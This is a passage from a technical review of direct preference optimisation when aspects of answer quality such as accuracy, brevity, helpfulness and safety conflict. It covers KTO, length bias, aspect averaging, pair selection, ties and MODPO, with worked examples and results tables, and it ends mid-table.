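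No algorithm can always recover the average ranking from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. If two answers each win half their comparisons, everyone may be indifferent, or two equal camps may disagree strongly. Halpern and colleagues point out that one comparison per person can't distinguish these cases, but two can under fairly mild conditions. Suppose each camp preferred its answer by 4 points. A person asked twice would make the same choice about 96% of the time, compared with 50% for an indifferent person. In practice the two questions would have to be different but related, because people remember their earlier choices.

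### Opposite pulls

For a pair with repeated labels, the conflict is easy to see in DPO's gradient. Let $p$ be the fraction of labels that favour A, and let $z$ be A's implicit reward minus B's. The labels for A push $z$ up with a strength of $p\,\sigma(-z)$, and those for B push it down with a strength of $(1-p)\,\sigma(z)$. Leaving out the factor β, the net push is

$$p\,\sigma(-z)-(1-p)\,\sigma(z)=p-\sigma(z)$$

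At the start of training $z=0$, so the net push is $p-0.5$. It would be 0.5 if everyone preferred A, and 0 if the labels were evenly divided. With the two judges' pooled labels, it is −0.054, which favours B about a ninth as strongly as unanimous labels would favour A.

Opposing updates cancel when $\sigma(z)=p$, which is the right outcome if the aim is to match the overall win rate. But most pairs have only one label, so conflicts usually occur between different prompts. The labels may favour a long, accurate answer to one prompt and a short, less accurate answer to another. Because the network uses the same weights for both prompts, the two updates can partly undo each other. The model can learn when to favour each aspect only if something in the prompt indicates it, such as a request for a one-line answer.

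Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single*, derive what DPO leaves out in this situation. They assume that each label comes from one known aspect and that the policy should maximise the average reward over all $\kappa$ aspects. The loss for a pair becomes

$$-\log\sigma\big(\kappa M_\theta+\Delta\phi\big)$$

where $M_\theta$ is the usual difference between implicit rewards, and $\Delta\phi$ is the rejected answer's total lead on the other aspects. When the other aspects disagree with the label, $\Delta\phi$ is positive and the pair has less influence.

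Suppose a label based on accuracy favours A, and the scores in the first table serve as rewards. B leads by 3 points on brevity, so the pair's weight at the start of training is $\sigma(-3)$, or 0.05. If A led by 3 points instead, the weight would be 0.95. Ordinary DPO starts both pairs at 0.5 because its loss doesn't include brevity scores. Such conflicts are common enough to matter. Zhang and colleagues found that an aspect contradicted the overall preference in nearly 30% of UltraFeedback samples.

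Lou and colleagues' reward models show how much two aspects can conflict. A model trained on helpfulness labels correctly predicted 67.1% of held-out helpfulness labels, but only 37.1% of harmlessness labels. One trained on harmlessness labels scored 71.0% on harmlessness and 35.4% on helpfulness. Learning one aspect therefore made each model worse than chance at predicting the other. The effect should be weaker in ordinary data, because Lou and colleagues had altered theirs to add conflicts, such as refusals that were harmless but unhelpful.

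They also tested DPO on a single label that combined both aspects. Their own method, which trains on one aspect at a time, produced a better answer than this version of DPO in 55% to 87% of comparisons, depending on the test and the model's size. This is weak evidence against single labels in general, because their combined label put harmlessness first and picked the winner at random when both answers were harmless, which discarded the helpfulness labels for those pairs. A label based on a sensible weighted sum would have been a fairer test.

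Conflicts elsewhere in the data can even make a reward model reverse a preference that every judge shares. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof of this by Ge and colleagues for reward models that compute a weighted sum of fixed features. With some sets of answers and judges, the best-fitting model gives the answer that every judge prefers a lower score than the alternative. Changing the weights to fit that preference would worsen the fit to many others. A model that could give every answer its own score wouldn't make this mistake, and the theorem doesn't show how often large networks make it.

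### Preferences that fit no single score

Sun and colleagues argue that no single score can agree with every aspect's ranking. This is true whenever a preference conflict exists, but a score for overall quality only has to match the overall choice, not the separate rankings for accuracy and brevity. Judge 1's preferences involve a conflict between A and B, and the totals of 3.8 and 3.3 still represent them correctly.

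A stronger case is one in which the overall choices themselves form a circle. Suppose three answers have these ranks:

| | Accuracy | Brevity | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer C | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Answer D | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Answer E | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

A judge who always picks the answer that wins on more aspects will prefer C to D, D to E, and E to C. These preferences are circular, so no set of scores can reproduce them.

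If the dataset contains equal numbers of the three comparisons, the DPO loss is lowest when all three implicit rewards are equal. Raising C above D improves the fit to one comparison but worsens the combined fit to the other two by more. The model therefore predicts a 50% chance for choices that the judge makes every time, and the three answers keep the same odds relative to each other as under the reference model.

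Equal rewards may be reasonable, since each answer beats one rival and loses to the other. Halpern and colleagues describe a voting method for such cycles, the maximal lottery, which would give each answer a probability of one third. DPO gives the same result if the reference model already assigns the three answers equal probability. But DPO's tie depends on each pair being compared equally often. If the dataset contained twice as many comparisons of C with D, the best-fitting scores would put C 0.84 points above D, with E halfway between them. C would then seem to be the best answer even though the judge's preferences were the same.

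The cycle arises because this judge counts the aspects won and ignores the margins. Someone who adds up weighted scores can never produce a cycle. But a group can, even if each member is consistent. If three people each cared about only one column of the table, a different one for each person, a two-to-one majority would prefer C to D, another D to E, and another E to C.

### When a single score is enough

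A single score can represent any fixed trade-off, and a flexible enough policy can learn it through DPO. The trade-off can vary between prompts because the score depends on the prompt as well as the answer, so brevity can count for more when a user asks for a quick reply. A single score fails when the trade-off changes for reasons that don't appear in the text, such as the identity of the labeller, or when the judge's choices form a cycle.

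Many labels together can also reveal what one label leaves out. Judge 1's choice of A over B showed only that the weight for accuracy was above 0.6. Suppose the same judge then prefers an answer that scores 3 for accuracy and 5 for brevity to one that scores 4 and 2. That choice requires a weight below 0.75, so the two labels together place the weight between 0.6 and 0.75. DPO doesn't calculate these weights, but a model trained with it on enough varied pairs can learn a score that reflects them.

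Buyl and colleagues offer a way to estimate such implicit priorities from real, ordinary preference pairs. They count how often the labeller sides with each of two principles when the two favour different answers. They then give every principle a rating, like a chess player's, so that the difference between two ratings predicts which principle the labeller will side with. The method relies on another model to judge which answer each principle favours.

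This works only if the aspects don't always vary together across the pairs. If the more accurate answer in a dataset is always the longer one, no number of labels can show whether the labellers wanted accuracy or length. The learned trade-off is also fixed once training ends, so a developer who later wants shorter answers needs new training or a method designed to keep the aspects separate.

### Why reward models share the problem

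A reward model trained on the same labels loses the same information. Its loss has the same form as DPO's, so it would produce the same pooled gap of −0.22 and the same three-way tie. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved their Borda result for reward models, and Shirali and colleagues extended it to DPO. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out more generally that every method of this kind implicitly defines a rule for collective decisions. PPO can't restore the missing information, because it gets preference information only from the reward model's scores.

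Siththaranjan and colleagues show the effect on real labels. They trained reward models on the two parts of Anthropic's data, separately and together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer from a chatbot. They counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

| Training labels | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness labels |
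|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both together | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model is a compromise that kept most of the accuracy on helpfulness. But merging the labels gives a developer no way to specify that a harmful answer is never acceptable, however helpful it is. This problem comes from the merged data, so it would also affect DPO, which would train on the same pairs.

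Shirali and colleagues tested both methods on one artificial problem. They relabelled Anthropic's data to match the preferences of three imaginary groups, who preferred long, short and medium-length text, and trained Llama 3 8B either as a reward model or with DPO. When each label came from a randomly chosen group, the reward model ranked 89.6% of test pairs in the same order as the average reward, compared with 67.4% for DPO's implicit reward.

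They then drew labels from all three groups for each pair until the groups agreed, and used only the agreed label. This raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points for both methods, to 93.9% for the reward model and 71.7% for DPO. The equal gains suggest that the mixed labels had lowered both methods' accuracy about equally. DPO's much lower accuracy must have another cause, perhaps that implicit rewards are sensitive to exact wording, as Razin and colleagues found.

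### Good-or-bad labels for single answers

Some methods don't need pairs. *KTO* (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization; Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trains on single answers that people have marked as desirable or undesirable, as with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in a chatbot. It compares an answer's log-ratio with a reference point, an estimate of the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. Training pushes the log-ratio above that point for desirable answers and below it for undesirable ones.

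KTO's thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels can show that A and B are both good enough to use, or both unacceptable, whereas a preference pair always has a winner and a loser. But a thumbs-up doesn't record whether the person liked the accuracy or the brevity, or how they traded one off against the other.

To train models with KTO, Ethayarajh and colleagues often made labels from existing pairs, marking each chosen answer as desirable and each rejected one as undesirable. They call this assumption naive. When both answers are good, it labels the slightly worse one as bad. Even so, KTO with such labels scored 53.5% on GSM8K, compared with 40.0% for DPO, when both started from the same Mistral-based model and trained on UltraFeedback. KTO still scored 50.0% when trained on only one answer from each pair. Good results therefore don't require pairs, but GSM8K mainly measures correctness, so these scores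 are little evidence of how KTO handles trade-offs between aspects of quality.

KTO also handles disagreement between labellers differently from DPO. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer one answer and 40% the other. DPO's best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of the majority's answer over the minority's by $1.5^{1/\beta}$, which is 1.5 at β = 1 and about 58 at β = 0.1. If the reference model favours the minority's answer by more than that factor, the minority's answer stays more likely. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that, with default settings, KTO's update always moves the odds towards the majority's answer.

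The KTO paper acknowledges that siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness. It also does nothing for the 40% in the minority, who may have cared about a different aspect. The paper leaves to future work any version of KTO that uses detailed scores or balances several goals.

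## How often do aspects disagree in real data, and does labelling them separately help?

Aspects of quality disagree often enough to affect training. Zhang and colleagues found conflicts in nearly 30% of UltraFeedback samples. Rating each aspect separately and averaging the ratings has produced slightly better DPO models than using a single overall score. Keeping only the pairs in which the aspects mostly agree has helped more in some tests, but a model can learn little from such pairs about how to trade one aspect off against another.

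### Measuring the disagreement

UltraFeedback's four aspects are helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. These overlap, since an untruthful answer is rarely helpful, so conflicts may be more common in datasets whose aspects overlap less, such as helpfulness and safety.

A stricter test finds much more disagreement. *Learning from Noisy Preferences* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied Pick-a-Pic, a dataset in which people choose between two generated images. It counted a pair as clean only if five automatic scorers all agreed with the person's choice. According to the paper's project page, 176,999 of 851,293 pairs passed, or about 21%. The scorers also make mistakes, so the other 79% aren't necessarily conflicts between aspects. If each scorer matched the human choice 73% of the time, with independent errors, all five would match it in about 21% of pairs even if the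 aspects never conflicted.

Overall labels also change with the way developers ask for them. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared ratings of single answers with direct choices between two answers. The two methods gave the same result only 40% to 42% of the time, whether the labeller was a person or an AI model. Ties explain part of this, as people judged the answers equal in 30.9% of direct comparisons and gave them equal ratings in 40.8% of cases. But two unrelated sets of labels with those shares of ties would match about 33% of the time, so the agreement was not much better than chance.

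### What overall scores miss

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to rate the overall quality of answers from 1 to 5, and a different group to check the same answers for ten kinds of error. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the source text had much less effect, although both are serious faults in a summary or set of instructions. Harmful content had no measurable effect, but it occurred in less than 1% of the answers, so this doesn't show that people ignore harm.

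Separate labels don't fully solve the problem, because a labeller's general impression can influence each one. Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers some answers that a model had written for a different prompt. These answers were irrelevant but should have been no less factual than the others, yet crowdworkers reported more factual errors and contradictions in them.

A confident tone also misled the crowdworkers. The researchers used hidden instructions to make models write more assertively or more cautiously, and checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves. The crowdworkers missed factual errors that the researchers found, and missed more of them in assertive answers. An accuracy label is therefore only useful if the labeller checks the facts.

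Even experts' overall preferences can be a poor guide to safety. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, analysed 26,804 choices by more than 736 clinicians, who also scored the answers for accuracy and harmlessness from −2 to +2, where −1 or lower meant a clinically meaningful failure. Clinicians preferred GPT-OSS 120B to every other model, but 18.0% of its harmlessness scores were failures, compared with 6.8% for Llama 3.3 70B, which came second from last in preference.

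Across the 12 models in the paper's main table, preference and harmlessness failures are almost unrelated, with a correlation of about −0.06 (the paper's chart gives −0.61). The models didn't all answer the same questions, so this comparison can't show which is safest. Elhassan and colleagues also compared the two answers within each pair and found that differences in length, clarity and completeness explained slightly more of the clinicians' choices than differences in accuracy and harmlessness did. They call length, clarity and completeness surface features, though a clear and complete answer may well be more useful to a doctor.

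### Length bias

Developers rarely intend to reward length, but DPO can learn to favour it from a small difference in the data. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) found that chosen answers averaged about 5% longer than rejected ones in Anthropic's dialogue data and about 8% longer in the Reddit summaries. After DPO, the models' answers averaged about twice the length of those in the data, well outside the usual range. Two-stage RLHF also lengthens answers (*From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, 2026).

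Longer answers also make DPO look more effective than it is. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) tested Tülu 2 models on AlpacaEval and on a version that compares answers of similar length. In two of the comparisons, matching for length cut DPO's gain in win rate from 4.73 to 3.20 points and from 6.47 to 5.10, so most of the gain remained.

Park and colleagues' remedy subtracts a penalty of α per token from the reward. Going through the DPO derivation again gives the loss

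$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)+\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big)$$

where $|y|$ is an answer's length in tokens. With α = 0.01, a pair whose chosen answer is 100 tokens longer starts training with a weight of 0.27 instead of 0.5. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.73. The penalty treats brevity as another aspect with a known score, so pairs where the better answer is also shorter count for more.

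At the same β, the penalty shortened answers without significantly changing the win rate. It also kept answers from getting much longer when β was lowered. Models trained with the penalty and a lower β wrote answers about as long as those from ordinary DPO at β = 0.5, but their win rates were almost 20% higher in dialogue and almost 15% higher in summarisation.

Pairs where the shorter answer wins can also help balance those where the longer answer wins. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* describes DPO runs on UltraFeedback pairs split by whether the chosen answer was longer or shorter. DPO collapsed when trained only on pairs with a shorter chosen answer, but the mixed dataset gave better results than either part alone.

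### Merging helpfulness and safety into one label

Xu and colleagues showed that the choice of pairs can change the balance between helpfulness and safety. They used SafeRLHF, a dataset of more than 30,000 expert comparisons. Each pair has separate labels for the more helpful answer and the safer answer, and each answer is also labelled safe or unsafe.

Ordinary DPO needs a single winner, so Xu and colleagues merged the labels by choosing the more helpful answer if both were safe and the safer one otherwise. They trained Llama 2 7B on the merged labels and scored the results with the dataset's official evaluation models. The helpfulness scores are relative to Beaver, the model released with the dataset.

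| Training | Safety rate | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, fine-tuned on general instructions | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO on all pairs | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after extra fine-tuning on safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |
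| PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 |
| PPO after extra fine-tuning on safe answers | 99.6% | +4.47 |

Extra fine-tuning on safe answers from the dataset raised the safety rate by 16.4 points without any change to the preference labels. Xu and colleagues attribute the gain to a closer match between the model's own answers and those in the preference pairs.

Removing pairs in which both answers were unsafe then improved safety and helpfulness. The preferred answer in such a pair is still unsafe, so DPO had been learning to favour one unsafe answer over another.

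Also removing pairs in which both answers were safe raised the safety rate to 95.8%, but helpfulness fell below the starting model's. This happened because the merging rule uses the helpfulness label only when both answers are safe, so removing those pairs removed every helpfulness label from the training data. Each remaining pair had one safe and one unsafe answer, and the safe one was always marked as preferred.

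PPO improved both aspects with merged labels, so a model trained on one label per pair doesn't have to become less helpful to become safer. Iterative DPO became as safe as PPO but remained much less helpful. Models did all of this scoring, so it's unclear whether people would have noticed the same differences.

### Averaging aspect scores

A developer can also combine the aspects before choosing a winner, by averaging each answer's scores. This leaves the DPO loss unchanged. Ivison and colleagues tried it on UltraFeedback, with 60,908 pairs and the same 13-billion-parameter starting model in both runs:

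| Skill | Winner chosen by overall score | Winner chosen by average aspect score |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 55.6 | 55.3 |
| Reasoning | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Coding | 46.5 | 45.9 |
| Truthfulness | 67.6 | 69.3 |
| Safety | 92.1 | 91.9 |
| Instruction following | 51.1 | 52.8 |
| Average | 60.3 | 61.0 |

The average aspect score produced a gain of 0.7 points, the same as PPO's average lead over DPO in that study. Three skills improved by about two points each, and the others declined slightly. Zhang and colleagues found a difference in the same direction with Llama 3.1 8B, whose length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 (adjusted for answer length) was 20.0% with overall scores and 22.2% with averaged ones.

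HelpSteer also labels each aspect separately, but it offers weaker evidence that this helps. Training on its 9,270 pairs gave an average score of 58.0, compared with 58.1 for Anthropic's 158,530 pairs. But the datasets also differ in their prompts, answers and labellers, so the separate labels may not be the reason HelpSteer did about as well with far fewer pairs.

Averaging the aspect ratings might help simply by reducing noise. If four ratings had independent errors of similar size, their average would have half the typical error of one rating, even if the aspects never conflicted. However, rating four aspects takes about four times as many annotations as giving one overall score.

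Averaging still imposes a single trade-off between aspects, usually with equal weights. An answer that scores 5 for three aspects and 1 for truthfulness averages 4, the same as an answer that scores 4 for everything. A developer who considers a truthfulness score of 1 unacceptable would need a different rule.

### Selecting pairs in which the aspects agree

Zhang and colleagues studied a cheaper kind of data, in which each pair has a label for only one aspect. One pair might record which answer is more truthful, and another which is more helpful. They select pairs using the preference-divergence term, the extra quantity in their multi-aspect version of the DPO loss, which measures how far the other aspects contradict the label. In practice, they estimate it as

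$$\mathrm{PD}=-\sum_{k'\neq k}\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\hat r_{k'}(x,y_w)-\hat r_{k'}(x,y_l)}{q_{k'}},\,-1,\,1\right)$$

where $k$ is the aspect behind the label. A small reward model $\hat r_{k'}$ estimates the scores for each of the other aspects. Dividing by $q_{k'}$ puts the gaps on a similar scale, and clipping limits each gap to between −1 and 1.

Suppose a label for truthfulness favours answer A. If A's scaled leads on the other three aspects are 0.8, 0.5 and −0.2, the divergence is −1.1, which shows fairly strong agreement. If the signs are reversed, the divergence is +1.1 and the other aspects mostly favour B. Zhang and colleagues keep the pairs with the lowest divergence and train on them with ordinary DPO. They prove that, under certain assumptions, this choice minimises both an upper and a lower bound on the multi-aspect loss, though not necessarily the loss itself.

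They tested the method on UltraFeedback with three levels of conflict, giving each pair a label for one of its four aspects. The selection methods kept 30% of the pairs. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, starting from an SFT model that scored 14.0%:

| Training data | 10% conflict | 20% conflict | 30% conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 21.1% | 18.1% | 16.4% |
| Random selection | 19.6% | 18.5% | 18.8% |
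| Highest divergence | 12.3% | 12.6% | 12.5% |
| Lowest divergence | 26.1% | 25.2% | 24.7% |
| Lowest divergence, without length correction | 22.9% | 22.5% | 22.1% |

Ordinary DPO did worse as conflict between aspects increased, while training on the selected pairs worked well at every level of conflict. Selecting the pairs and training on them took 18.6 GPU-hours, compared with 33.6 for training on the full dataset. It also outperformed training on the full dataset with averaged aspect scores, which reached 22.2%.

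Much of that lead depends on the length correction. Zhang and colleagues penalise length in the small reward models and train them on a more balanced mix of longer and shorter winning responses. Without these steps, selection by divergence did about as well as averaging. A version that ignored the separate aspects and used one reward model for overall quality scored between 21.8% and 23.3%. The results support selecting pairs carefully, but they don't show that the discarded pairs were harmful mainly because their aspects conflicted.

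The poor result for high-divergence pairs is also less surprising given that their labels favour the answer that does worse on most other aspects. Training on these pairs teaches the model to prefer answers that are worse overall, at least when all four aspects count equally. The same pairs might be useful with a label based on the average score, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test this separately.

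### Evidence from images and video

Similar tests are possible with image and video generators, which are usually diffusion models that start with random noise and remove it in steps. The exact probability of an image is too hard to compute, so Diffusion-DPO adapts the DPO loss to use how accurately the model predicts the noise in an image instead.

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) built *VisionReward*, a scorer that answers about 60 yes-or-no questions about an image or video. The questions are grouped into dimensions such as quality and agreement with the prompt. They found that people's choices in Pick-a-Pic were biased in several detailed aspects, and that a model trained on those choices was also biased.

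They then generated videos and chose training pairs in two ways. Ordinary DPO used pairs with a large enough difference in total score. In 1,456 of these 5,270 pairs (28%), the winner did worse than the loser on at least one dimension. The stricter method kept a pair only if the winner was at least as good on every dimension, and accepted smaller differences in total score to obtain a similar number of pairs.

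| | Agreement with prompt | Quality | Movement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.733 | 0.660 | 0.053 | 4.303 |
| Ordinary DPO | 1.697 | 0.680 | 0.034 | 4.515 |
| DPO with consistent pairs | 1.766 | 0.688 | 0.042 | 4.573 |

Ordinary DPO raised the total score but made the videos follow their prompts less closely. Training on consistent pairs reversed that decline, although the videos still had less movement than the original model's. The same scorer chose the pairs and evaluated the results, so a model that learned to exploit the scorer's errors would also have scored well.

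Liu and colleagues' method, Semi-DPO, first trains on the 21% of Pick-a-Pic pairs that all five scorers agreed on. It then relabels the other pairs with the trained model, keeps the confident labels, and trains again. A pair can have different winners at different denoising steps, such as one image in the early steps, which determine the composition, and the other in the later steps, which add detail.

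The Stable Diffusion 1.5 model scored 0.569 on ImageReward after training on the clean pairs and 0.816 after two rounds with new labels. Papernotes' unofficial summary of *Learning from Noisy Preferences* gives 0.339 for Diffusion-DPO on the original labels. ImageReward was one of the five scorers used to select the clean pairs, so its scores favour the method. But the ranking was the same on MPS, a scorer not used in the selection, with 12.74 for Diffusion-DPO, 13.04 for clean pairs and 13.51 for the final model. Dropping four fifths of the labels therefore seems to have helped, but using those images again with better labels helped more.

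Other projects avoid adding up aspect scores because a high score on one can hide a loss on another. *VIBE* (2026), which describes an image-editing system, rejects weighted sums because optimising for attractive images can make a model follow editing instructions less faithfully. *BalancedDPO* (Tamboli, 2026) chooses the image that wins on a majority of scorers, so the scores don't need to be on the same scale. However, a majority vote counts a narrow win as much as a large one, and it can produce circular preferences, which no single score can represent.

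Better data may also make changes to the loss unnecessary. *ViPO* describes a modified DPO loss that did better than Diffusion-DPO on the noisy Pick-a-Pic data. On a new dataset with more reliable preferences, that loss worked best at the setting that reduces it to ordinary DPO.

### Allowing ties

Ordinary DPO has no label for ties, so when a labeller can't choose between two answers, developers often discard the pair or pick a winner anyway. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of training DPO on nearly equal pairs with a forced winner. For translation, they used the two outputs with the closest quality scores, and for summarisation, the pairs with the smallest margin under an earlier DPO model.

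Adding tied pairs reduced performance on both tasks at nearly every distance from the reference model. It also kept the policy closer to that model, because when two answers each win half the time, the best DPO policy keeps the reference model's odds between them.

Chen and colleagues then replaced the Bradley–Terry model with two older models that give ties their own probability. In the Rao–Kupper model, a labeller notices a difference only if it is large enough. With $d$ as the difference between the implicit rewards and $\alpha$ as the threshold, the probabilities are

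$$p(\text{first wins})=\sigma(d-\alpha),\qquad p(\text{second wins})=\sigma(-d-\alpha)$$

and the remainder is the probability of a tie. Chen and colleagues set $\alpha=\log 3$, or about 1.10, so two equal answers tie half the time and each wins a quarter of the time. If the first answer leads by 2 points, it wins 71% of the time, ties 25% and loses 4%. Training on a tied pair moves $d$ towards zero, while training on a clear preference increases it.

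With this change, or with a similar model by Davidson, adding tied pairs no longer reduced performance, so ties are worth recording. But a tie doesn't show whether two answers are equally good on every aspect or have strengths that cancel out. Chen and colleagues' tied pairs had similar overall scores, so the experiments don't test how well tie labels work when aspects conflict. For pairs with such conflicts, training on a tie label would push the policy to keep the reference model's preference, which may not be the trade-off that developers want.

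### What discarded conflicts could have taught

Suppose a developer keeps only pairs in which the winner is at least as accurate and at least as brief as the loser, and better on at least one of the two. Any judges who give both aspects some positive weight would then choose the same winners, whether they weight accuracy at 0.7 or 0.4. The remaining labels therefore can't be used to estimate how much brevity a user would give up for a more accurate answer.

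The model will still make some trade-off between aspects when it writes an answer. That trade-off may depend on which aspect differed more in the remaining pairs, or which was easier to learn, rather than on anyone's priorities. UltraFeedback's aspects overlap, so one answer can often be better on all of them, and the trade-off then matters less. It matters more for a medical question where a complete answer has to be long, or a request where the most helpful answer carries some risk.

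Zhang and colleagues' method is less strict than this example, because one aspect can disagree as long as the total favours the winner. Semi-DPO reuses the conflicting pairs, but relabels them with a model first trained on the pairs without conflicts. Neither method collects human judgments on how to resolve the conflicts it finds.

Elhassan and colleagues keep the conflicting pairs but relabel them where needed to give accuracy and harmlessness explicit priority over the clinician's preference. If a clinician prefers one answer but scores the other higher for accuracy or harmlessness, the other answer becomes the winner. They used this rule to rank existing models, not to train new ones. The rule fails when accuracy and harmlessness favour different answers, because it then reverses the clinician's choice whichever answer they preferred.

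## How can DPO be trained on several aspects at once?

If a dataset has a label or score for each aspect, developers can use all of them in training instead of discarding conflicting pairs or forcing each pair into a single verdict. They still have to combine the aspects, and most methods do this with a weighted sum, known as scalarisation. One such method, MODPO, has matched or beaten reinforcement learning with several reward models while using less than a third of the computation. But it needs a reward model for every aspect except one, and most of the evidence for it and competing methods comes from automatic scorers.

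### Weighting the losses and averaging the models

The simplest approach is to compute an ordinary DPO loss for each aspect's labels and add the losses with weights, such as 0.7 for accuracy and 0.3 for brevity. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* that mixing separate datasets for each aspect has the same effect. The sampling proportions then act as the weights.

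This doesn't give the best policy for the weighted reward. In the earlier example, answer A scored 5 for accuracy and 1 for brevity, and answer B scored 3 and 4. If these scores are the true rewards and labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, A wins 88% of comparisons on accuracy and 5% of those on brevity. As with the two judges' pooled labels, weighting the losses averages these percentages instead of the rewards, so the policy learns a different gap:

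| Weights for accuracy and brevity | A's lead in weighted reward | A's lead learned from weighted losses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 (judge 1) | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.14 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 (judge 2) | −1.00 | −0.49 |

The two gaps happen to be close for judge 1, but for judge 2 the learned gap is only half the intended one. With a single label per aspect, the sizes of the gaps are lost. At weights of 0.7 and 0.3, A's learned lead would be 0.85 whether A was slightly or much more accurate than B.

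Another approach trains a separate policy on each aspect and then takes a weighted average of their parameters. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, call the DPO version of this "DPO soups". Two training runs are enough to produce a model for any weighting of two aspects, and the averaging takes almost no computation.

The best policy for accuracy alone is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(r_1/\beta)$, and the best for brevity alone is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(r_2/\beta)$. Averaging their log-probabilities with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, then rescaling, gives a policy proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp((0.7r_1+0.3r_2)/\beta)$, which is exactly the best policy for the weighted reward. Averaging their parameters gives the same result only if the log-probabilities change linearly with the parameters, and in a neural network they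 may not.

### MODPO

Zhou and colleagues' own method, Multi-Objective Direct Preference Optimization (MODPO), builds the weighted reward into the DPO loss. Suppose the reward to maximise is $w_1r_1+w_2r_2$, where the weights add up to one. The formula that DPO uses to express a reward through its best policy now applies to the whole sum:

$$w_1r_1(x,y)+w_2r_2(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

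The labels in the preference pairs concern only the first aspect, so the next step solves for $r_1$:

$$r_1(x,y)=\frac{1}{w_1}\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-w_2r_2(x,y)+\beta\log Z(x)\right)$$

In the comparison of two answers, $Z(x)$ cancels as before. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy in training and $r_2$ with a trained reward model $r_\phi$ gives the loss

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{1}{w_1}\big[\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big]-\frac{w_2}{w_1}\big[r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big]\right)\right]$$

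where $\hat r_\theta$ is the usual implicit reward. The second bracket, with its coefficient, is the margin term. It tells the loss how much of the pair's total reward gap comes from the other aspect.

In the example, A scores 2 points higher than B on accuracy and 3 points lower on brevity. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the best policy's implicit reward is higher for A than for B by $0.7\times2-0.3\times3=0.5$ points. Substituting this into the loss gives $(0.5+0.9)/0.7=2.0$, which equals the accuracy gap. The policy therefore predicts the accuracy labels correctly, although its implicit reward gap is only a quarter of the accuracy gap.

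With judge 2's weights, the policy's margin should be −1.0, and the loss again contains $(-1.0+1.8)/0.4=2.0$. So the policy learns to prefer B, even though 88% of the labels it trains on favour A.

Two losses described earlier are special cases of MODPO. Zhang and colleagues' multi-aspect loss uses equal weights, and Park and colleagues' length penalty needs no reward model.

MODPO needs a reward model for every aspect but one, so five aspects require four reward models. It can reuse these models for every choice of weights, but their errors affect the policy directly. If the brevity model estimated the true gap of 3 points as 6, the margin for judge 1 would change from 0.5 to −0.4 and the policy would prefer the wrong answer.

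Zhou and colleagues compared MODPO with multi-objective RLHF, which uses reinforcement learning to maximise the same weighted sum of rewards. They trained models with several weightings and plotted the scores for both aspects. The ideal result is the Pareto front, the set of models that cannot be improved on one aspect without getting worse on another.

The safety experiments used 10,000 pairs from BeaverTails, which labels helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The first experiment relabelled the pairs with two existing reward models and treated these as the true rewards. MODPO's front was at least as good as that of multi-objective RLHF. MODPO usually did better on helpfulness, while RLHF was slightly better on harmlessness, perhaps because a model can easily learn to refuse. MODPO also beat loss weighting and DPO soups. When the experiment used the original human labels, with GPT-3.5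 and GPT-4 as judges, MODPO's front was better than RLHF's.

The question-answering task combined overall human preference with relevance, factuality or completeness. MODPO beat multi-objective RLHF in all three combinations when both were similarly far from the reference model. This result is weaker evidence because the reward models used in training also scored the outputs.

MODPO took 4.0 GPU-hours to train one safety model, while multi-objective RLHF took 13.8. For question answering, MODPO took 9.4 GPU-hours and multi-objective RLHF took 34.0. But each choice of weights for the objectives requires a separate training run.

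Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, tested whether developers can predict when one MODPO model will improve two aspects together. They paired helpfulness with other aspects in HelpSteer, which has human scores, and trained Llama 2 7B at five weights for each pair:

| Second aspect | Pairs in conflict with helpfulness | Weights at which both aspects improved |
|---|---|---|
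| Correctness | 2.7% | All |
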